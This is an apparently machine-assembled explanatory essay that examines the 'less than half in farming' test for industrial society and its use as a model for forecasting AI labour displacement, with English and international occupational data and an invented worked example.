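# The farming-share threshold for industrial society as a model for forecasting when AI displaces most human labour

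## The less-than-half test and what it would mean for AI

The farming-share threshold is a rule of thumb that an agrarian society (one that lives mainly by growing crops) becomes industrial when less than half of its population works directly in farming. According to the usual dates, a few Italian city-states had crossed the threshold by about 1500, Britain was well past it by 1800, and the rest of Western Europe and the United States had crossed it by the mid-19th century.

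Most people used to farm for a living. In rich countries very few do now, and one percentage, the share of people who farm, tracks the whole change. If artificial intelligence (AI) is going to do most of the work that people do today, forecasters would like a similar percentage to watch and a past case to compare it with.

The half mark for a kind of work is the point at which it falls below 50% of the total. For farming, the total is usually the labour force, meaning everyone working or seeking work, and the agricultural labour share is the percentage of the labour force whose main work is farming. The rule concerns the whole population, so this measure departs from it a little. Historians can rarely count what whole populations did, and many of their data series cover only men.

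### Where the rule comes from

Online reference works give the rule without citing a source. It probably comes from *Principles of Human Ecology* (Richerson, Borgerhoff Mulder and Vila, 2001), a university course manual that grew out of lecture notes and offers the rule as "one useful definition". The reference-work version matches the manual's almost phrase for phrase, including the aside about Italian city-states.

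The manual's definition covers "commercial and industrial societies" together, an important detail that was later lost. Some Greek city-states lived mostly by sea trade and imported their grain, and Venice and its neighbours did much the same around 1500. Richerson and colleagues think a few of the Italian cities probably had half their people outside farming by then. They know of no exact estimates, but infer this from how urban the cities were and how much food they imported. These places had no steam engines, and crossed the line because people elsewhere grew their food.

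So trade alone can get a few small societies past the test and make them look modern, but, as the manual points out, only industrial production lets a large part of the world's population leave farming. The manual also acknowledges that the cut-off has "an arbitrary element". Its purpose is to single out mostly urban societies, where people with a direct stake in getting food no longer dominate by numbers or by power. Half is a sensible cut-off because below it farmers are no longer the majority, but the argument doesn't require anything else to change at 50%.

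Sociologists who classify societies mostly define industrial society by its technology rather than by the share of people who farm. The standard scheme is Gerhard Lenski's, set out in the textbook *Human Societies*, whose later editions he wrote with Patrick Nolan. *Types of Human Societies*, a University of North Carolina course page that adapts a table from the textbook, sorts societies by whether they have plant cultivation, metallurgy, the plough, iron and inanimate energy sources. Industrial societies have all five, and advanced agrarian societies lack only inanimate energy. The table dates the emergence of industrial societies to about 1750 and gives no workforce percentage. Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *Looking at Lenski* (2016) likewise describes an industrial society as one that depends heavily on complex machinery and on energy from sources such as coal, oil and nuclear fission.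 Lenski also classifies a society by the technology available to its most advanced part, so a society can count as industrial while most of its people still farm.

The two tests can date the same society centuries apart. Venice qualifies around 1500 by the workforce test, but no society qualifies until the 18th century by Lenski's. Richerson and colleagues knew about this disagreement and describe their choice of the workforce test as a judgment call. They chose it because they see the rise of the West as one smooth path from 1500 onwards, with the Industrial Revolution growing out of it.

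For forecasting, the more important difference is about causes. *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Stratification with Societal Taxonomies* (Owen, 2007) suggests that a good classification should sort societies by something that causes their other differences, or at least relates to the cause. Lenski's scheme tries to do this. In it, better ways of getting food produce a surplus, the surplus frees people to specialise, and new occupations follow. On that account, the share of people in farming is a result of this process. A forecaster can use it to tell when the change has happened, but needs a theory of what drives the change to predict it.

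### Later majority tests

The sociologist Daniel Bell also used the share of workers to define a kind of society. *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973) sets a majority test for the society that follows the industrial one. *The Arrival of Post-Industrial Society*, an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, quotes Bell's "first and simplest characteristic" of such a society, which is that most of the labour force works in services and no longer in agriculture or manufacturing. In the United States, services employed about half of all workers in the late 1940s and over 60% by the late 1960s, so the country already met Bell's test when his book was published.

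The percentage was only part of Bell's account. In *Welcome to the Post-Industrial Society*, he says the main difference is that innovation comes increasingly from codified theoretical knowledge and less from chance inventions. In the passages from the 1999 edition of the book in New Learning Online's *Daniel Bell on the Post-Industrial Society*, he adds that communication replaces transport as the basic infrastructure and knowledge replaces labour as the source of value. A poor country full of street vendors and domestic servants could pass the services test without meeting any of these other criteria.

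In *The Information Economy* (1977), a study for the US Department of Commerce, Marc Porat added up the work of producing, processing and distributing information, including office work inside firms that sell other things. For 1967 this came to about 46% of US national output, but workers in information occupations earned about 53% of all labour income. Whether information work had passed the half mark therefore depended on whether it was measured by output or by pay.

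The British sociologist Frank Webster argued in *Theories of the Information Society* (1995) that counting information workers cannot show that a society has changed in kind. Webster objected that nobody had explained why the change should come at one percentage rather than another, and that the counts treat very different jobs as equal. A few people with very important knowledge might transform a society more than any number of clerks.

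This is a good objection to a theory of history, but a weaker one to a forecast. A forecaster can use the 50% line without believing that life becomes different at 50.1%, because people can agree in advance on what would count as crossing it and check later whether it happened. But they must also agree on what the percentage is a share of, and Porat's figures show how easily the answer can change with that choice.

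### Karnofsky's 50%

The best-known use of a majority test for AI is in Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky wanted a term for AI that matters on the largest historical scale, whether or not it resembles a human mind, and chose "transformative AI". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that older terms, such as "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), suggest that the systems to worry about are the human-like or very general ones. Karnofsky's post gives two definitions of transformative AI.

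The rough definition is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The detailed one is a list of three descriptions, any one of which is enough:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI that could perform, unaided and at a cost in the same range as human workers, the tasks that in 2016 filled most of the world's full-time jobs "and/or over 50% of total world wages".
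- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its centre, if it becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

The description in terms of jobs and wages is the one that resembles the farming rule. Karnofsky does not derive the 50% from anything, but gives two reasons for thinking the bar is high enough: AI that could do this much would probably be enough to transform the economy, and AI with abilities that broad would probably far surpass people in some areas, and so meet one of the other descriptions as well. Karnofsky notes that neither definition strictly implies the other.

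The "and/or" creates two thresholds, half of jobs and half of wages, and passing either is enough. Pay differs enormously between countries, so the tasks that make up most of the world's jobs are not the ones that earn most of its wages. AI that could do office work in rich countries but no manual work might pass the wage threshold long before the job threshold.

Karnofsky's definition also fixes the list of tasks as it stood in 2016, so it never counts new tasks, meaning kinds of human work that arise after machines have taken over older work. The farming share, by contrast, is measured against all the work people are doing at the time, so every new factory or office job lowers it.

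The 50% threshold also doesn't measure how large the transformation is. In a later note, Open Philanthropy complained that most people who encountered the rough definition misunderstood it, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had accustomed them to something much smaller. The note compares historical events on six measures of human empowerment and well-being, not on the share of people in each kind of work. By those measures, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution is much larger than the change that followed the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

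### What AI could do and what it does

Karnofsky's 50% is a capability threshold, a forecast target defined by what AI could do at competitive cost. The farming rule is based on the work people actually do, so its closest equivalents for AI are deployment thresholds, which are defined by what AI is actually used to do. An AI system could meet Karnofsky's description while every office and factory carried on as before, at least for a while, because managers had not yet bought it, regulators had not allowed it, or nobody had worked out how to fit it into the business.

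Thresholds based on AI's capabilities are easy to confuse with thresholds based on its effects, and the term "transformative AI" adds to the confusion. The entry *Transformative AI* on the discussion forum LessWrong distinguishes the term from AGI by saying that it refers to AI's effects rather than specific capabilities. That is true of the rough definition, but enough tests could settle whether AI meets the description with the 50% figure, without anyone looking at the economy. In a footnote, Open Philanthropy suggests an intermediate case in which developments in AI might lock in an enormous impact decades before anyone feels most of it, just as the eventual effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810.

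Farming's share of the population fell before machines could do most of the work, whereas most people expect AI to become capable first and be deployed afterwards. According to Richerson and colleagues, Britain's agricultural population had fallen to about a third of the total by 1800, and England's had dropped below half even earlier. No machine of the time could have done most of a farm labourer's tasks, and tractors came much later. For this earlier period, the manual describes better livestock, legume rotations, winter fodder and new crops such as potatoes and maize, which let a farmer feed more people, though people still did the work.

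This is a problem for the comparison because a capability threshold like Karnofsky's, applied to farming, would have been reached after farming's share of employment fell below half. The farming record therefore contains no example of the lag that AI forecasters most want to know about, between machines being able to do most of the work and actually doing it. At best, it shows how long workers take to leave farming once fewer of them are needed.

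### Five half marks for AI

Applying the "less than half" test to AI requires choosing what to count. There are at least five reasonable choices, two of which involve tasks, the units of work within a job. A nurse's tasks, for example, include giving injections, writing notes and calming people down.

- Tasks AI could do. AI can perform, at a cost comparable to a person's, tasks that fill more than half of today's working hours. This is close to Karnofsky's version.
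- Work AI does do. Take all the work that gets done and price each piece in the hours a person would need for it. AI does more than half.
- Labour share of income. Pay for human work falls below half of national income.
- Adults employed. Fewer than half of adults have a job.
- Occupations gone. More than half of today's occupations, weighted by how many people work in them now, no longer exist.

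Only the count of tasks AI could do is a capability threshold. The amount of work AI does measures deployment directly, and the remaining three are possible effects of deployment that can also have other causes. For example, a country with many pensioners and students can have fewer than half of its adults in work even without AI.

These measures can differ widely, as an invented economy shows. It has 160 adults, of whom 100 work, so 62.5% of adults have a job. There are 20 occupations with five workers each, and every worker does one unit of work a week. National income is 1,000 coins a week and each worker earns 6, so the labour share of income is 60%. Then AI spreads as follows.

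| Year | Today's tasks AI could do | AI's share of all work done | Labour share of income | Adults employed | Today's occupations gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 60% | 62.5% | 0 of 20 |
| 5 | 55% | 5% | 59% | 62.5% | 0 of 20 |
| 10 | 70% | 29% | 48% | 62.5% | 2 of 20 |
| 20 | 85% | 54% | 42% | 59% | 6 of 20 |
| 30 | 95% | 73% | 38% | 56% | 11 of 20 |

By year 5 AI could do 55% of the original tasks, so anyone who had forecast a capability threshold can claim to have been right. Almost nothing has changed in practice, though, because firms use AI for only 5 units of work beside the 100 that people still do. By year 10 AI does 40 units. All 100 workers still have jobs, some of them in new tasks, but the owners of the AI systems take more of the income and the labour share falls below half. In year 20 AI does more than half of the work, with 110 of the 205 units, and 95 people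 do one unit each. It takes until year 30 for more than half of the occupations to disappear. Employment never falls to half, as 90 of the 160 adults still work.

The column that counts AI's work is hard to interpret. AI can do 110 units in an economy that used to need only 100, because people use more work when it is cheap, and much of AI's output may be work that no one would ever have paid a person to do. By this measure, machines began doing more than half of all physical work long ago, since one excavator moves as much earth as a crowd of people with shovels, but hardly anyone describes that as the end of human labour. A forecaster can avoid the problem by counting only the tasks that people did in year 0, but that leaves out any work people have since moved on to.

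In another version of the example, nobody who loses work finds any more. AI takes over 60 of the original 100 units, or 60% of the work, spread evenly so that three of the five people in every occupation lose their jobs. Only 40 of the 160 adults still work, which is 25% and well below the half mark for employment. Every occupation survives, with two people in each. The labour share could be above or below half, depending on pay. If the 40 keep their old wage, they earn 240 of the 1,000 coins, or 24%. If their skills are scarce and none of the unemployed can replace them, their pay might rise to 13 coins each, and labour would take 52%.

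Both runs involve displacement, in which machines take over work that people did. Reallocation, in which those people or their children move into other paid work, happens only in the run where the table applies.

The farming rule is closest to the count of occupations gone, because it tracks how many people remain in the old kind of work. In year 30 of the table, the nine surviving occupations would employ 45 people at their old size, half of the 90 at work, so a farming-style count would reach its half mark at about that time. In the second run, the same count among people at work would not change, because all 40 of them are still in the old occupations. A forecaster who applied the farming rule to AI unchanged could see the indicator stay at 100% while most of the jobs in an economy disappeared.

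### A model nobody has built

No published AI forecast appears to use the 50% farming threshold. Karnofsky's post comes closest. One of its definitions uses the Industrial Revolution as a yardstick and the other uses a 50% line, but the post never connects the 50% to the share of people who farmed. Anyone who wants to use the farming threshold as a forecasting model has to combine historians' counts of farm workers, economists' models of why labour leaves a sector and how AI might affect labour, studies of where displaced workers went, surveys of AI researchers, and recent measurements of AI at work. These sources address different questions, and their percentages are rarely shares of the same thing.

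## When farming fell below half of work in England

In England, the share of working men who farmed fell below half in the later 17th century, probably around the 1680s. Women were less likely to farm, so the share for the whole labour force fell below half earlier, most likely between the 1630s and the 1670s. These dates are estimates because historians can use the national census for both sexes only from 1851 onwards. For earlier centuries, they have to work from records made for other purposes.

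### The records

The earliest of these records come from the poll tax of 1381, when collectors in some places wrote down how each taxpayer made a living. *The Sectoral Distribution of the Labour Force and Labour Productivity in Britain* (Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen, 2011) uses returns from 22 counties that cover 25,203 men and 5,089 women. Towns are over-represented in these returns, so the paper gives rural places 80% of the weight and larger and smaller towns 10% each.

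The evidence for 1522 comes from muster rolls, which are lists from a military survey. Only the rolls for the city of Coventry, the Babergh district of Suffolk, and Rutland record occupations systematically. With the same weights, the tiny county of Rutland has to represent four-fifths of England. The rolls also omit women.

From 1600 to 1800 the richest source on occupations is probate documents (wills and the inventories that valued a dead person's goods). Baptism registers sometimes give the father's occupation, and from 1813 the law required them to. Nearly all of the 11,400 Anglican registers for 1813–20 survive, but before then only the years around 1710 have enough registers that record occupations, spread widely enough, for a national estimate.

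Historians also use social tables, in which a single writer estimated how many families belonged to each rank or trade. Gregory King made one for 1688 out of concern about wartime finances, and Joseph Massie made one for 1759 as part of a campaign against the sugar lobby. Patrick Colquhoun drew on the first census to make one for about 1801.

All these sources assign people to one main occupation, although many weavers kept cows and many farming households wove cloth. Broadberry and colleagues cite two studies which found that these two kinds of side work largely cancelled out.

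### Correcting the wills

The longest series for men comes from a Cambridge project on Britain's occupational structure, led by the historian Leigh Shaw-Taylor. In *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?*, Shaw-Taylor reports that the project has more than a million probate observations for 1600–1800. But richer people were much more likely to leave a will or an inventory, so a simple count would be badly wrong.

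Sebastian Keibek, then a doctoral student, found a way to correct it. Some parishes have both probate documents and baptism registers, and the registers cover every social group. Keibek compared the two to work out how likely men in each occupation were to leave a probate document. Farmers were 20 times more likely than labourers to leave one.

An invented village shows how the correction works. It has 50 farmers and 100 labourers, and 40% of the farmers but only 2% of the labourers leave a probate document. The archive then contains 20 farmers and two labourers, as if farmers outnumbered labourers ten to one. Counting each labourer's document 20 times gives 20 farmers and 40 labourers, which is the true ratio. The same multipliers can then correct the documents from places without a usable register.

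The correction is least certain for the 17th century, when farming's share of work fell below half. Very few registers from before about 1700 record occupations reliably, so the estimates for that century use multipliers from later decades. This assumes that a labourer's chance of leaving a will, compared with a farmer's, had not changed much. Some evidence for this comes from a 1660 poll tax in the Northwich district of Cheshire, which covered all but the poorest men. Of the men it covered, 65% were in farming, compared with 67% in the corrected probate documents for the same district.

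Wallis, Colson and Chilosi (2017), in *Structural change and economic growth in the British economy*, tried a different correction on a separate collection of about 415,000 English probate records. In most periods, between a tenth and a fifth of the men who died in the counties they studied had left a usable record. They compared counties and decades with high and low proportions, and found that when the proportion rose by one percentage point, farming's share of the records rose by about 0.1 points on average, because more of the smaller farmers appeared. They then estimated what the shares would be if every man had left a record. For Herefordshire in the 1650s, where just over 10% had, the correction adds 8.66 points to farming's share.

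Going from 10% to 100% is a big extrapolation, and they describe the results as a best guess at the level. They are more confident about the trend, partly because London guild records of apprentices' fathers' occupations show it too. The share of fathers who farmed fell from 59% in 1580–99 to 35% in 1660–79. These shares are too low, since farmers' sons often had a farm to inherit and did not need a trade.

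### Where to put the labourers

Many men appear in the records only as "labourers". A labourer might have dug a farmer's ditches, carried bricks for a builder, or done both in the same year. Historians have to decide how many of these men to count as farm workers, and for the late 17th century this decision can determine whether farming's share of work comes out above or below half.

Broadberry and colleagues divided labourers between farming and industry using a regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with others. If districts with more farmers also have more labourers, the labourers probably worked for the farmers. In the 1522 rolls, every 100 men with a named farming occupation were associated with about 37 labourers, and every 100 in industry with about 20. Broadberry and colleagues therefore assigned 64% of labourers to farming and 36% to industry. For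 the 1381 poll tax, the same method gave 85% and 15%. The Cambridge researchers also used a regression, but theirs accounted for the amount and quality of farmland in each district. They estimated that about 84% of labourers worked on farms in 1813–20.

Broadberry and colleagues kept the 64% from 1522 for the social tables. King's table for 1688 has 1.38 million working families, including an allowance they added for domestic servants. Of these, 227,440 have a named farming occupation and 598,180 are "labourers, cottagers and paupers". If 64% of this second group worked in farming, the farming total is 610,275 families, or 44.1%, which they treat as the share for men.

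The economic historian Nicholas Crafts had used the same table in 1985 and got 55.6%. He assigned all the labourers, cottagers and paupers to farming, which alone would make the share 59.7%. He also made a larger allowance for domestic servants, which brings the share down to within a tenth of a point of 55.6%. These two assumptions about people whose work King did not describe account for almost all of the disagreement.

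If more than about 78% of King's labouring families worked on farms, most English men were still in farming in 1688. With the 85% that Broadberry and colleagues found for 1381, farming's share of men would be 53%. Wallis and colleagues think the division of labourers behind the 44.1% is probably more accurate than Crafts's, but given the Cambridge figure of 84% for the early 19th century, Crafts may not have been far off. King's table therefore can't settle whether the share of men in farming had fallen below half by 1688. The probate documents and baptism registers are better evidence because they record the occupations of individual men, though researchers still have to decide which of the labourers in them worked on farms.

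### The series side by side

The table shows farming's share of workers in each series. It uses Wallis and colleagues' corrected figures for the counties they could follow throughout. Where a date falls between two of their 20-year periods, the table gives the figures for both.

| Date | Men, England and Wales (Shaw-Taylor) | Men, England or Britain (Broadberry and colleagues) | Men and women, England or Britain (Broadberry and colleagues) | Men, England (Wallis and colleagues) |
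|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1381 | 78% | 69.6% | 59.8% | – |
| 1522 | – | 67.1% | 58.1% | – |
| About 1600 | 64% | – | – | 68–70% |
| About 1650 | – | – | – | 62% |
| About 1700 | 47% | 44.1% | 37.6% | 52–53% |
| About 1760 | 43% | 41.9% | 36.0% | 49–51% |
| 1801 | – | 34.5% | 30.8% | – |
| 1813–20 | 42% | – | – | – |
| 1851 | 28% | 27.2% | 23.5% | – |
| 1911 | 11% | – | – | – |

The two figures for men in 1381 differ by more than eight percentage points, although both come from the poll tax. The historian Richard Smith made the Cambridge estimate. The figures differ partly because the estimates rely on different places, and partly because they differ on whether the many servants in the returns worked in the house or in the fields.

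The figures for men and women together are lower than those for men alone because a smaller share of women farmed. They are also much less certain. Broadberry and colleagues assume that women did 30% of all work in every period before the mid-19th century. They had no evidence on what women did in 1522, so they reused the 1381 figure of 37% in farming. For 1700, 1759 and 1801 they used the 1813–20 figure of 22.3%. These reused figures make women's farming share appear to fall by almost 15 points between 1522 and 1700, but nobody knows when it fell. That apparent fall accounts for 4.4 points of the 20.5-point decline in the whole labour force's farming share over those years.

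### Clark's case for a late shift

The economic historian Gregory Clark has argued that workers left English farming much later. Clark and colleagues used wills to estimate that 61% of workers were in farming in 1560–79 and 59% in 1652–60. Clark's estimate for 1817 was 42%. On this view, the move out of farming began only in the late 18th century, which fits Clark's broader claim that England was no richer in 1800 than for most of the time since 1200.

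Broadberry and colleagues accept the two earlier estimates but reject the one for 1817 because it covers only men and, they say, includes miners. They instead use Shaw-Taylor's earlier figure of 31.4%, which covers both sexes and excludes mining. Shaw-Taylor has since given 42% for men with mining excluded, so the objection about miners may no longer apply, though the one about women still does. With the same allowance for women's work, the 42% for men would become about 36% for the whole labour force.

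Wallis and colleagues explain why Clark's wills seemed to show no change before the 1650s. Their collection includes all of Clark's data for the 1650s and most of it for the 1560s, and the raw shares are basically the same in the counties that overlap. Their results differ from Clark's because they interpret the wills differently.

One difference is that men made their wills at about 53 on average, while the average worker was 39, so wills from the 1650s reflect the occupations of an earlier time. Wallis and colleagues treat Clark's 59% as a figure for around 1630, when the decline had barely begun.

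Clark's estimates also leave out London, where hardly anyone farmed. The city grew from about 80,000 people in 1550 to about 400,000 in 1650, or from 2.6% to 7.5% of England's population. If 62% of workers outside London had farmed at both dates, London's growth alone would have lowered the national farming share by about three percentage points.

The wills for the 1560s are a skewed sample because they come mostly from the south. Cheshire, the only northern county included, supplied just 92. Church courts were also still getting better at keeping records, which probably raised farming's share of the wills regardless of any change in its share of work.

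Wallis and colleagues tested whether the rival estimates could all be right. They used their wills only to measure the trend in farming's share and took its level from other historians. They drew one line through Clark's redated estimate and another through the figure that Broadberry and colleagues took from King's table. The two lines were rarely more than a percentage point or two apart, and the Cambridge estimate for about 1710 fitted them as well. Clark's numbers are therefore compatible with a rapid move out of farming in the 17th century, although Clark's account rules this out.

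### Dating the half mark

None of the series has a figure of exactly 50%, so the date has to be estimated by drawing a straight line between the nearest figures on either side. In the Cambridge series, men's share fell from 64% in 1601 to 47% in 1701. At a steady pace, the 14-point fall to 50% would have taken 82 years, which gives a date of about 1683.

| Who is counted | Estimates on either side | Date of half mark |
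|---|---|---|
| Men, Cambridge series | 64% in 1601, 47% in 1701 | 1683 |
| Men, uncorrected wills | 53% around 1650, 47% around 1670 | 1660 |
| Men, corrected wills | 52% around 1710, 48% around 1730 | 1720 |
| Whole labour force, 1522 and 1700 estimates | 58.1% in 1522, 37.6% in 1700 | 1592 |
| Whole labour force, accepting Clark's 59% | 59% in 1656, 37.6% in 1700 | 1675 |
| Whole labour force, Clark's 59% redated | 59% in 1630, 37.6% in 1700 | 1659 |

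For men, the 1683 date falls between the two dates from the wills studied by Wallis and colleagues. The later of these, 1720, depends on estimates for a period in which they trust their series less, because the counties it covers become less typical of England after 1700. In the corrected series, the share of men in farming rises back above half, to 51%, in 1760–79, but the baptism registers show no such rise.

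For the whole labour force, 1592 is probably too early. That date comes from assuming that farming's share fell steadily for 178 years, with no evidence from the years in between, and nearly all the other evidence suggests that most of the fall came after 1600. Broadberry and colleagues themselves conclude that the share stayed fairly constant until the 1650s. A rough alternative estimate combines the Cambridge figures for men with the assumption that women's share fell from 37% to 22.3% between 1601 and 1701. Farming's share of the whole labour force then falls from about 56% to about 40% over the century and crosses 50% in about 1637.

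The date when farming fell below half of work in England shifts by perhaps half a century depending on whether we count only men or everyone, and by about as much again depending on which sources we use. A forecaster measuring how long England took to get from that point to a later one should not treat the starting date as known to the decade.

Taken literally, the rule gives a much earlier date, because it counts the whole population, including children and others who do no paid work. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that 627,000 of England's 2.42 million people worked in farming in 1381. That is only 26%, so England would already have counted as an industrial society.

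The literal rule would have been very hard to fail, because even if every worker had farmed, farm workers would have been less than half of the population. Broadberry and colleagues assume that people under 16, who made up 37.5% of the population, were not in the labour force, and that 97% of males and 42% of females aged 16 or over were. This makes the labour force 43% of the population. The rule makes sense only if it refers to a share of the labour force, or if it counts whole families as farming people when the earner farms.

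### Wales and the English regions

Most Welsh men still worked in farming after the share in England had fallen below half. In the wills collected by Wallis and colleagues, the share of Welsh men working in farming stays above 60% through 1779, and above two-thirds after correcting for missing records. The Cambridge series combines the two countries, so the share for men in England alone probably fell below half a little before 1683.

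Parts of England were also far from the national figure. In 1813–20, when 42% of men in England and Wales farmed, the share was above 70% in some districts and below 5% in others, with the lowest shares in London and on the coalfields. During the 18th century, large parts of the south and east lost industry, mainly because cloth-making was concentrating on the northern coalfields. A farm labourer in one of these areas in 1800 could have lived among people who mostly farmed, more than a century after farming had fallen below half of work nationally.

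### A century before the factories

Farming fell below half of men's work in England about 100 years before factories and steam power became important. According to Shaw-Taylor, in *When did England and Wales industrialise?*, the share of men in England and Wales who worked in the secondary sector (manufacturing, building and utilities) rose from 30% in 1601 to 43% in 1701. Most of these men used hand tools, and many worked at home or in village workshops. Factories powered first by water and then by steam spread from the late 18th century, but the sector's share of men stayed close to its 1701 level until after 1900.

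Unlike Venice, England got its farming share below half without importing its grain. Its last major famine, in 1597–98, killed 1–2% of the population at a time when about 64% of men farmed. By the 1690s fewer than half of England's men farmed, yet apparently no one there starved when terrible weather ruined harvests across north-western Europe. In the early 18th century England and Wales exported more grain than they imported.

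The farming share is therefore a poor guide to the Industrial Revolution, at least in the country where it began. Between 1761 and 1813–20, while the first factories were spreading, the share of men in farming fell by only one point, from 43% to 42%. The change is much clearer in output. According to Broadberry and colleagues, British industry produced about 12 times as much in 1851 as in 1700, with about three times as many workers. Someone in 1800 who used the farming share to judge whether machines were transforming the economy would have concluded that very little was changing.

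### A falling share and more farm workers

The number of farm workers in England was probably growing even as their share of the workforce fell below half. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that farming employed 546,000 people in 1522 and 844,000 in 1700, and the share fell below half sometime between those dates.

From 1700 to 1851, farming's share of the British labour force again fell, from 37.6% to 23.5%, while the number of farm workers rose from 1.03 million to 1.54 million. The population more than tripled, and the labour force grew by about 4.2 million. Farming accounted for only about half a million of those extra workers.

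The total number of people working on farms went up, so these figures do not show displacement of farm workers as a group, though individual families certainly lost land and work. Forecasters who tracked today's occupations this way would need the number of workers as well as the percentage to know whether AI was replacing anyone.

These numbers are rough. The figures before 1851 come from estimates of the total population and fixed assumptions about how many people worked, so part of the rise follows from the method. The 1851 figure also doesn't quite match the share for that year, since 23.5% of the labour force that Broadberry and colleagues give would be 1.62 million people. Either number is well above the 1700 figure. Shaw-Taylor likewise finds that farming in England and Wales employed 1.7 times as many people in 1851 as in 1600.

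## When other countries crossed the half mark

The Netherlands probably crossed the half mark in the late 16th century, about a hundred years before farming fell below half of men's work in England. Germany followed in the 1860s, France and the United States around 1880, Japan in the late 1920s, China in 2000 and India around 2011. These dates are based on very different kinds of evidence, and a few are little better than guesses.

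### Where the dates come from

Few countries counted occupations before the 19th century. Wingender (2014), in *Agriculture and Development*, lists the earliest censuses with employment data for several countries, including those of 1846 for Belgium, 1849 for the Netherlands and 1901 for India.

For earlier periods, Allen (2000), in *Economic structure and agricultural productivity in Europe, 1300-1800*, subtracted everyone in towns of 5,000 people or more from each country's population, and assumed that about 80% of the rest lived from farming in 1500. Several countries have better evidence for that percentage by 1800, and Allen drew a straight line between the percentages for the two dates.

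For the Netherlands, this method puts 57% of the population in farming in 1500 and 49% in 1600, so the share reached half in about 1584. *Structural transformation*, from CORE Econ's economics textbook, puts farming at 60% of the labour force in 1500 and 40% in 1700, which suggests about 1600. The 80% is an assumption, but the early date doesn't depend on it much. Even if 80% of Dutch country people had still been farming in 1700, the growth of the towns alone would have brought the share below half by about 1665.

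The date for Belgium is much less certain. Allen puts farming at 52% of the population in 1600, 47% in 1700, 51% in 1750 and 49% in 1800. He had no Belgian evidence for 1800, so he borrowed the Dutch estimate that 62% of country people farmed, whereas the Belgian census of 1846 implies 77%. Using 77% for 1800 raises that year's farming share from 49% to 60%, and the 17th-century fall below half disappears.

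The same census put farming as a whole at 51%, so Belgium probably fell below half for good soon afterwards. The economists Brunt and Fidalgo give only 26% for 1845, in a table that Max Roser reproduces in the data notes *Agricultural Employment*. The census is better evidence because it counted people.

Litvine's draft *French Occupational Structure, Industrialisation and Economic Growth France, 1695 to the Present* provisionally estimates that France's farming share fell from 58.6% in 1851 to 48.5% in 1881, which implies that it crossed half in about 1877. Brunt and Fidalgo's figure of 59% for 1870, combined with the 43% for 1901 cited in Hu's *Intersectoral Migration of Agricultural Labor and the Big History of Humankind* (2017), would put the crossing later, in about 1887.

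The Japanese figures need an adjustment because many farmers had a second job. Saito and Settsu (2024), in *Changing occupational structure and sectoral labour productivity differentials in Japan's economic growth*, counted a farmer who also wove silk as half a farm worker and half a manufacturing worker. In Yamanashi prefecture in 1879, 83% of workers gave farming as their main occupation, but the adjusted share is about 78%.

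Saito and Settsu's national figures imply that farming, forestry and fishing fell from about 58% of the labour force in 1909 to about 43% in 1940. The share then rose by about ten points after the war, when factories closed and the cities ran short of food. Part of the rise may come from a change of method, since the figures from 1947 onwards count only main jobs. Either way, Japan's share seems to have fallen below half twice.

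The table also uses American figures from *Spatial Structural Change* (Eckert and Peters, 2022) and a description of South Korea from Our World in Data's *Structural transformation* (2017). Where a date falls between two figures, it is again an estimate based on an assumed steady pace of change between them.

| Place | Half mark | Total used | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | About 1584–1600 | Population; labour force | 57% in 1500, 49% in 1600 (Allen); 60% in 1500, 40% in 1700 (CORE Econ) |
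| Belgium | Soon after 1846, possibly first in the 17th century | Population; workforce | 52% in 1600, 47% in 1700, 51% in 1846 (Allen); 26% in 1845 (Brunt and Fidalgo) |
| Germany | 1860s | Workforce | Prussia 60% in 1845, 49% in 1870 (Brunt and Fidalgo) |
| France | About 1877–87 | Workforce | 58.6% in 1851, 48.5% in 1881 (Litvine); 59% in 1870 (Brunt and Fidalgo); 43% in 1901 (Hu) |
| United States | About 1880 | Employment | 50% in 1880 (Eckert and Peters) |
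| Sweden | After 1870, probably early 20th century | Workforce | 80% in 1870 (Brunt and Fidalgo) |
| Italy | After 1901 | Workforce | 58% in the 1860s (Allen); 59% in 1901 (Hu) |
| Spain | After 1900 | Workforce | 61% in 1870 (Brunt and Fidalgo); 68% in 1900 (Hu) |
| Japan | About 1927, again about 1950 | Labour force, with forestry and fishing | 58% in 1909, 43% in 1940, 49% in 1950 (Saito and Settsu) |
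| South Korea | Late 1960s or 1970s | Employment | Largely agrarian in about 1967 (Our World in Data); 10.6% in 2000 (Hu) |
| China | 2000 | Employment | 50% in 2000 (Hu) |
| India | About 2011 | Employment; labour force | 51.1% in 2010 (Hu); 40% in 2019 (CORE Econ) |
| World | Before 1991 | Labour force | 40% in 1991 (Hu) |

The Swedish date is an inference. Sweden's farming share would have had to fall by a percentage point a year to go from 80% in 1870 to half by 1900, whereas the US share fell by only about 0.6 points a year in its fastest period.

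The world date is vague because the International Labour Organization (ILO) series starts in 1991, when the share was already well below half. Hu warns that the ILO revises these figures heavily in almost every edition. Hu also treats 40% as the midpoint of the change, reasoning that farming employed at most about 80% of workers. By that standard, the world reached the midpoint in about 1992.

### The mid-19th-century claim

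The usual dates, which put the United States and the rest of Western Europe past the half mark by the mid-19th century, are too early for the United States and all the large countries of continental Western Europe. The United States, Germany and France crossed about 10 to 40 years after mid-century, and Italy and Spain at least 50 years after. The dates are right for the Netherlands and nearly right for Belgium. According to Brunt and Fidalgo, even Wales still had 53% of its workers in farming in 1870.

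Shaw-Taylor reaches a similar conclusion by asking when the farming share in other countries fell to the level of England and Wales in 1650, about 55% for men. Germany got there in 1850, France in about 1870, and Spain and Italy not until the 20th century. Only the Netherlands moved out of farming comparably early.

Older tables match the modern dates better for the continent than for England. *Share of the Population in Agriculture, Early Industrial Countries, 1820-1910*, which reproduces figures from a 1989 book by the historian Jean-Pierre Rioux, shows about half the population of the first industrial nations as a group in agriculture in 1870. That fits Germany and France quite well. But it shows England reaching half in 1820, nearly 140 years after the date from the Cambridge series for men.

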